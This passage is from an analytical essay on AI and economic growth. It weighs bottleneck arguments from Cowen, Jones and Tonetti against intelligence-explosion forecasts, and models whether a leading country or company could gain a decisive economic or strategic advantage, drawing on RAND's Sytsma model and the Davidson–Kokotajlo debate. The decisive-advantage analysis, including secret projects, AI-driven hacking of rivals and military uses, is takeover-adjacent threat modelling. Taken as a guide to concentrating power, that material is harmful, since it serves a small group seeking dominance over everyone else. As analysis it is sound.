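4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value.
5. AI automates research and makes technology advance explosively.

The first and last are familiar from the case for explosive growth, and the second is cost disease from the customer's side. People who can buy almost anything cheaply may spend the money they save on land, a good school or a human therapist. The third is more distinctive because Cowen and Jones mostly ask whether the economy could produce much more, whereas Moll and Imas also ask who would pay for it. They say this is one reason AI differs from a million new workers, who would spend their wages.

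But the owners of the AI would still have the income and could spend it on more data centers, robots and factories. An economy can grow very fast for a while by building machines that build machines. Weak demand would probably make the transition difficult, but it doesn't clearly rule out rapid growth.

A list of conditions that must all hold can also make an outcome look less likely than it is. If each of the five had an independent 70 percent chance, the chance of all five would be about 17 percent. But the conditions aren't independent, since AI that could automate research would also help automate the rest of the economy. It also isn't clear that double-digit growth needs all five. If robots were cheap enough, reinvestment could produce it without an explosion in technology.

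Moll and Imas suspect that people in AI expect too much growth because they extrapolate from their own surroundings. A programmer in San Francisco whose job has changed completely in a year may be doing this, but the programmer's expectations for the next ten years could still be right.

### Whether automation could outrun the bottlenecks

A weak-link task limits growth only until a machine can do it. Jones and Tonetti's model also implies this. They list Davidson, Aschenbrenner, and Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu among the writers who have shown that automating both production and research could make growth explode. The dispute is about how soon machines will take over the last human tasks.

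With σ at 0.3 and automated tasks effectively free, the formula implies that output rises by roughly 35 percent each time the human share of today's costs halves. At the historical pace, machines take over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, so each halving takes about 40 years. At the computer industry's pace, it takes about 17. To produce growth of 30 percent a year in this way, the human share would have to halve about every 14 months.

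The blogger behind Bayesian Investor, who heard Jones speak in 2026, predicts general-purpose robots that match a typical worker around the end of the decade, and growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. The elasticity would then no longer matter much, because the weak links would be things like energy instead of people. Jones and Tonetti think people will keep some jobs for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or calming a patient with dementia at night. The blogger replies that robots will do whichever of these jobs growth requires, and that the others won't hold it back.

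GDP counts whatever people pay for, so if they spend most of their money on care from other people, total growth will be slow even while robot factories multiply. The forecast also relies on progress in physical work keeping up with progress in software, but the evidence of progress is much stronger for software. Jones cites measurements by the research group METR showing that in June 2024, AI had a 50 percent success rate on software projects that take people about 11 minutes. By mid-2026 it had the same success rate on projects that take people 12 hours, but nobody has comparable measurements for electricians' work.

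Coey (2026) makes other criticisms of the Jones and Tonetti model in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. The model treats ideas as a single stock that improves every task, although companies have a strong incentive to aim their research at the bottlenecks. It doesn't distinguish AI research from other research, so AI can't speed up its own development in particular. It also has no digital workers who can multiply faster than people. Its numbers come from decades in which AI could do very little, so progress since about 2021 barely affects them.

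The last objection is the strongest, because AI may change the relationships that Jones and Tonetti measured. The point about incentives is weaker. Companies have always wanted to automate their most expensive tasks, and Jones and Tonetti assume that companies did so, which means the historical pace already reflects those efforts. Coey concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them.

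Research on AI itself offers some support for Coey's second complaint. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argues that automation could speed up AI research dramatically even if some tasks remain hard to automate, as long as the rest happens fast enough. It cites estimates suggesting that AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half once AI does all the research, if no other bottleneck appears. At Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026.

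But Chan and colleagues say that nobody has good data on which research tasks will stay hard or how much those tasks will slow research. Experiments may need more computing power than companies have, and a single training run can take three months. Most importantly, faster AI progress may not lead to faster economic growth. They note that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, because experiments, new supply chains and regulatory approval all take time. Cowen makes a similar argument about drugs.

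### What AI's results in mathematics show

AI's mathematical results in 2026 are strong evidence against the view that the technology had stalled, but they count much less against Cowen, who already assumed it would keep improving. Moll and Imas even cite the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem as a sign that the explosion in capabilities has begun, yet they still think double-digit growth is very unlikely to follow soon.

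Mathematics is also unusually free of bottlenecks. A computer can check a proof within hours or days, and nobody has to recruit patients, pour concrete or get a permit. Both sides should therefore have expected AI to advance faster in mathematics than in medicine or construction, so AI's success there is weak evidence about which side is right about the rest of the economy.

The results do weaken one of Jones's examples. He writes that computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Chan and colleagues report that AI now sometimes predicts better than human experts which research ideas will work and which next steps are worth taking. If that becomes normal, choosing what to study will stop being a weak link, at least in fields where results come back quickly. In drug development, a company could choose far better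 candidates than it does today and still spend years testing whether they work.

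## What slower growth would do to a leader's economic advantage

Suppose the leading country produces 25 percent of world output, as the United States does now, and every other country grows at 2 percent a year for the next 20 years. The table shows the leader's final share at different rates of its own growth. The shares are illustrative, not forecasts.

| Leader's annual growth | Source of the rate | Leader's share after 20 years |
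|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Cowen's forecast | 27% |
| 4.5% | Middle of Moll and Imas's baseline | 35% |
| 7.8% | Rate needed to reach half | 50% |
| 15.4% | Extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues | 80% |
| 30% | Usual threshold for explosive growth | 98% |

At Cowen's 2.5 percent, the leader would need about 225 years to reach half of world output, the point at which Davidson thinks a country could outgrow the rest. Acemoglu's estimate would raise the leader's share even less. If the leader alone gained 1.5 percent of GDP over ten years, its share would rise from 25 to 25.3 percent. If either economist is right about growth, AI is very unlikely to let one country outgrow the rest of the world within a few decades. This conclusion is inferred from their growth figures and doesn't cover other routes to dominance.

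But the leader could reach half without explosive growth. The required growth rate of 7.8 percent is about a quarter of the usual threshold for explosive growth, and growth approaches 10 percent by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation. Someone who rejects explosive growth could therefore still expect one country to pull far ahead.

The gap between growth rates matters more than the leader's own rate. If the leader grew at 15.4 percent and everyone else at 12 percent, its share would reach 38 percent instead of 80 percent. The table assumes that AI speeds up growth in only one country, so the shares it shows are close to upper limits.

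The White House has argued that AI could create a large gap between countries. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (January 2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when industrializing countries pulled away from the rest. It shows the United States ahead on most measures, including private AI investment, which was $109 billion in 2024 against China's $9 billion. The paper also promotes the administration's policies for "American AI dominance".

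The council's growth figures don't imply much divergence. Apart from full automation, the highest estimate it lists is a GDP gain of 45 percent over ten years. If the United States got all of that and other countries got nothing, the US share of world GDP would rise from 25 to about 33 percent. A gain of 7 percent, which Goldman Sachs estimated for the whole world, would raise it to 26 percent. The council cites a 2001 paper by the economist Robin Hanson in which AI that can do every human task raises growth to 45 percent a year, but it mostly leaves such AI out of its analysis.

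The comparison with the Industrial Revolution does show that a modest gap in growth can matter if it lasts. According to the Council of Economic Advisers, the European Union's share of world output fell from 27 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 2025. This implies that its economy grew roughly 1.8 percentage points a year more slowly than the rest of the world's. A leader that grew at 4.5 percent a year for a century while others grew at 2 percent would end up with 79 percent of world output. Twenty years may also be too short to test Jones's view, since Conversable Economist describes the expected effect on growth as modest only "for a decade or two".

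### When a lead feeds on itself

These calculations fix the growth gap in advance. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the policy research organization RAND, models how a gap could widen by itself. A decisive economic advantage is a lead that feeds on itself until a rival's feasible policies can no longer restore balance. The model tracks three gaps between a leading and a following bloc:

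- The technology gap is the difference in how productive each bloc's technology makes its workers, both human and AI.
- The deployment gap is the difference in how widely the two blocs use AI.
- The hardware gap is the difference in the chips, data centers and energy available to run it.

The gaps usually tend to shrink as the follower copies, adopts and builds. But they also feed one another. Better AI encourages wider use, wider use produces data and experience that improve the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. When hardware is plentiful, a lead feeds on itself if:

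βρ > λ₁λ₂

β measures how strongly wider use improves technology, and ρ measures how strongly better technology encourages wider use. λ₁ and λ₂ are the rates at which the technology and deployment gaps would grow or shrink on their own. A value of −0.14 means a gap would halve in about five years. If both have that value, the right-hand side is about 0.02, and β and ρ need to be only slightly above 0.14 each. If λ₁ is positive, better AI directly speeds up further progress, which the report calls an intelligence explosion. The condition then always holds, because λ₂ is negative in every run, which makes the right-hand side negative.

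The model measures gaps in logarithms, so when a gap doubles, a twofold lead becomes fourfold, and the next doubling makes it sixteenfold. A self-reinforcing lead therefore grows at an ever-rising percentage rate, and the skeptics doubt that an economy can grow that way. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the gap would level off at a very large size.

Sytsma ran the model about 4,000 times with randomly chosen values, simulating 20 years each time. About 20 percent of runs converged, and 2,024 runs, about half, reached a 100-fold gap in income per person. Of those, 96 percent included self-reinforcing AI progress. In the remaining 30 percent or so of runs, the lead was reinforcing itself, but after 20 years the leader was on average only about 1.3 times as rich.

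These percentages are shares of sampled assumptions, not probabilities. The report draws λ₁ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five eighths of the runs assume self-reinforcing AI progress from the start. About 78 percent of those roughly 2,500 runs reached the 100-fold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the others. The values of β and ρ range from 0 to 1, and Sytsma says they have no empirical precedent. Even if both gaps shrank at the fastest rates in the sample, about 65 percent of random pairs of β and ρ would satisfy the condition above. Convergence is therefore rare more because of the chosen ranges than because of any evidence about AI.

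The leader would also have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower for 20 years to turn equal incomes into a 100-fold gap. Runs with self-reinforcing progress typically reached that gap in about ten years, which requires the income ratio to grow by 58 percent a year. If the leader grew at 4.5 percent a year and the follower at 2 percent, the leader would be 1.6 times as rich after 20 years.

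### What bottlenecks do to a lead in AI

RAND's main model treats AI as a perfect substitute for human labor. It therefore assumes away the bottlenecks that lead Cowen and Jones to expect slow growth. An appendix relaxes the assumption with this formula:

Effective labor per person = (1 + A^ε)^(1/ε), where ε = (σ − 1)/σ

A is the amount of AI labor per person, in human-worker equivalents, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between AI and people. Suppose the leader has 1,000 AI workers per person and the follower has 10:

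| Elasticity of substitution | Leader's effective labor | Follower's effective labor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 1,001 | 11 | 91 |
| σ = 2 | 1,064 | 17 | 61 |
| σ = 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.909 | 1.1 |

When σ is 0.5, a leader with a hundred times as much AI labor as the follower produces only 10 percent more. People are the scarce input, so the follower's ten AI workers per person already bring it to 91 percent of the maximum output that adding AI labor could achieve.

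Sytsma assumes that σ is above one, so human bottlenecks matter less as AI spreads. The last row applies the formula to a σ below one, using the elasticity that Korinek and colleagues chose for the tasks in an economy. The row also holds σ fixed, but if the leader's AI learned to do the work that still needed people, AI and human labor would become closer substitutes, and the ratio could move toward the top of the table.

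Even with strong bottlenecks, a separate technology gap would remain. If the leader's technology were three times as productive as the follower's, its income per person would be about 3.3 times as high once investment had adjusted. In RAND's model, the technology gap can widen without limit if AI progress reinforces itself, because better technology makes human workers more productive too. Cowen and Jones would presumably object to that assumption about workers, since a much better AI model may do little for a nurse or an electrician.

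### How slow growth gives rivals time to copy

Davidson's Forethought essay gives several reasons to expect a lot of technological diffusion, which would narrow the technology gap. Countries such as Japan and China have had catch-up growth. More recently, the Chinese company DeepSeek developed its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons for longer before it answers, it showed a graph of how performance improved with extra computing power, which made similar systems much easier to build. Rivals can also buy a robot and take it apart to learn how it works.

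Trade would spread technology further. AI is most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, and most of those are outside the United States. In one of Davidson's examples, workers in Germany follow instructions from American AI to build better robots in their existing factories. Germany would then have the robots, even if an American company took much of the profit. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that American companies were competing to make.

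The slower the growth, the smaller the advantage a leader gets from a delay in copying. Suppose copying takes four years, as long as the Soviet Union needed to match the first American atomic bomb, even with spies in the Manhattan Project. If two economies are otherwise identical and both grow at 2.5 percent a year, a four-year lead makes the leader's economy 10 percent larger than the follower's. At 4.5 percent growth it is 19 percent larger, and at 15.4 percent it is 77 percent larger. If output doubles every year, it is 16 times as large. These ratios stay constant as long as growth is steady and the delay doesn't change.

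The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thinks technology would spread too slowly for the followers to keep up. In the LessWrong discussion of Davidson's essay, he replied that leaks, spying and reverse engineering happen at human speed. If the leader were progressing at 100 times the normal pace, a copy that took months to make would be obsolete by the time it was finished. Davidson objected that the followers would have AI too, and that copying a finished product should be easier than inventing it. Kokotajlo answered that their AI would be far weaker, and that a six-month lead could equal 50 years of ordinary military progress.

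That reply is much weaker if the leader's economy grows slowly. A six-month lead then amounts to only six months of progress at the normal pace. Kokotajlo himself accepted that followers might catch up, or nearly catch up, if a burst of progress in AI software ended and industry then took many years to transform. Cowen and Jones expect a similar sequence, in which capable AI arrives first and the rest of the economy changes slowly.

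In 2019, Kokotajlo argued that a project could keep its discoveries secret and gain a decisive strategic advantage even if AI resembled a much faster Industrial Revolution. He later called one of the key arguments "importantly flawed" in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. Critics had pointed out that a secretive project gives up the income from selling its technology, so it falls behind financially when everyone else is growing quickly. Slow growth reduces that disadvantage, because investors or a government could fund the project for years without the rest of the economy outgrowing it.

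The models themselves have spread quickly so far. The Council of Economic Advisers cites a Microsoft report from November 2025 that found that seven countries had models among the world's top 200. Israel, the furthest behind of the seven, trailed the United States by only 11 months.

### Advantages that do not require fast growth

A country that copies a model still needs the hardware to run it widely. In a plain-language summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma warns that countries could have equally good AI but very unequal infrastructure. The Council of Economic Advisers estimates that the US had about 74 percent of the world's AI computing power in May 2025, nearly three times its share of world output. The estimate comes from a dataset that covers only 10 to 20 percent of global capacity. Still, a gap this large could matter even if GDP grew slowly.

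In RAND's model, scarce hardware at first limits how widely the leader can use its AI. But if the leader spends enough of its extra income on hardware, the shortage starts to keep the follower out. At a 100-fold income gap, a leader that invested a tenth of its income in hardware would spend ten times the follower's entire income every year.

The model's equations give a rough estimate of the spending this takes. If wider use improves technology at a middling rate (β = 0.5) and both the technology and hardware gaps would otherwise halve in about three and a half years, the lead becomes self-reinforcing once the leader spends nearly 6 percent of GDP a year on AI infrastructure. Companies now spend $840 billion a year on data centers, roughly 3 percent of US GDP. Nobody has measured the other values in the equations, so the threshold could be much higher or lower.

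This route is slower than an intelligence explosion and easier to block. Only 80 of the 2,024 runs with a 100-fold gap depended on it. Sytsma also tested a package of measures that slows the leader's AI progress and restricts its access to chips and infrastructure, starting when the leader is five times as rich. The strongest version prevented a 100-fold gap in 93 percent of runs without self-reinforcing AI progress, but in only 12 percent of runs with it. Slower divergence therefore gives rivals a better chance to respond, provided they have some control over what the leader needs.

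Jones argues that bottlenecks may also speed up AI's risks, because breaking a single weak link can do great damage. His examples are a bad actor using AI to hack the financial system or a virology lab. In Jones and Tonetti's formula with σ at 0.5, making software free would add only about 2 percent to output, but losing 90 percent of today's software would cut output by about 15 percent. A country could therefore gain little growth from AI and still use it to do serious harm to a rival's economy.

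A company could become very powerful by capturing much of a modest gain. RAND's model assumes competitive markets, but Sytsma acknowledges that economies of scale might concentrate the AI industry. Acemoglu's GDP gain of 1 to 1.5 percent would be worth about $250 billion to $375 billion a year in a $25 trillion economy. A company that kept half would have about $125 billion to $190 billion a year to spend on computing power, acquisitions and lobbying. But it would need more than 2,000 years at that rate to accumulate $400 trillion, Davidson's figure for the rest of the world's physical capital. Slow growth is much stronger evidence against a company outgrowing the rest of the world than against one dominating an industry or influencing a government.

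Military power can also grow before GDP does. Kokotajlo gives the example of Hernán Cortés, who he estimates conquered the Aztec Empire with less than a hundred-thousandth of the region's income. Cortés also had many thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed a large part of the population, so the example is weak evidence about technology alone. But a country with much better AI could use it to find flaws in a rival's software long before hospitals and construction firms had reorganized around the same models. New weapons would take longer, because they need testing and factories. Kokotajlo's point about the speed of copying is stronger for military power than for the economy as a whole, since AI software can improve quickly even while GDP grows at 2.5 percent.
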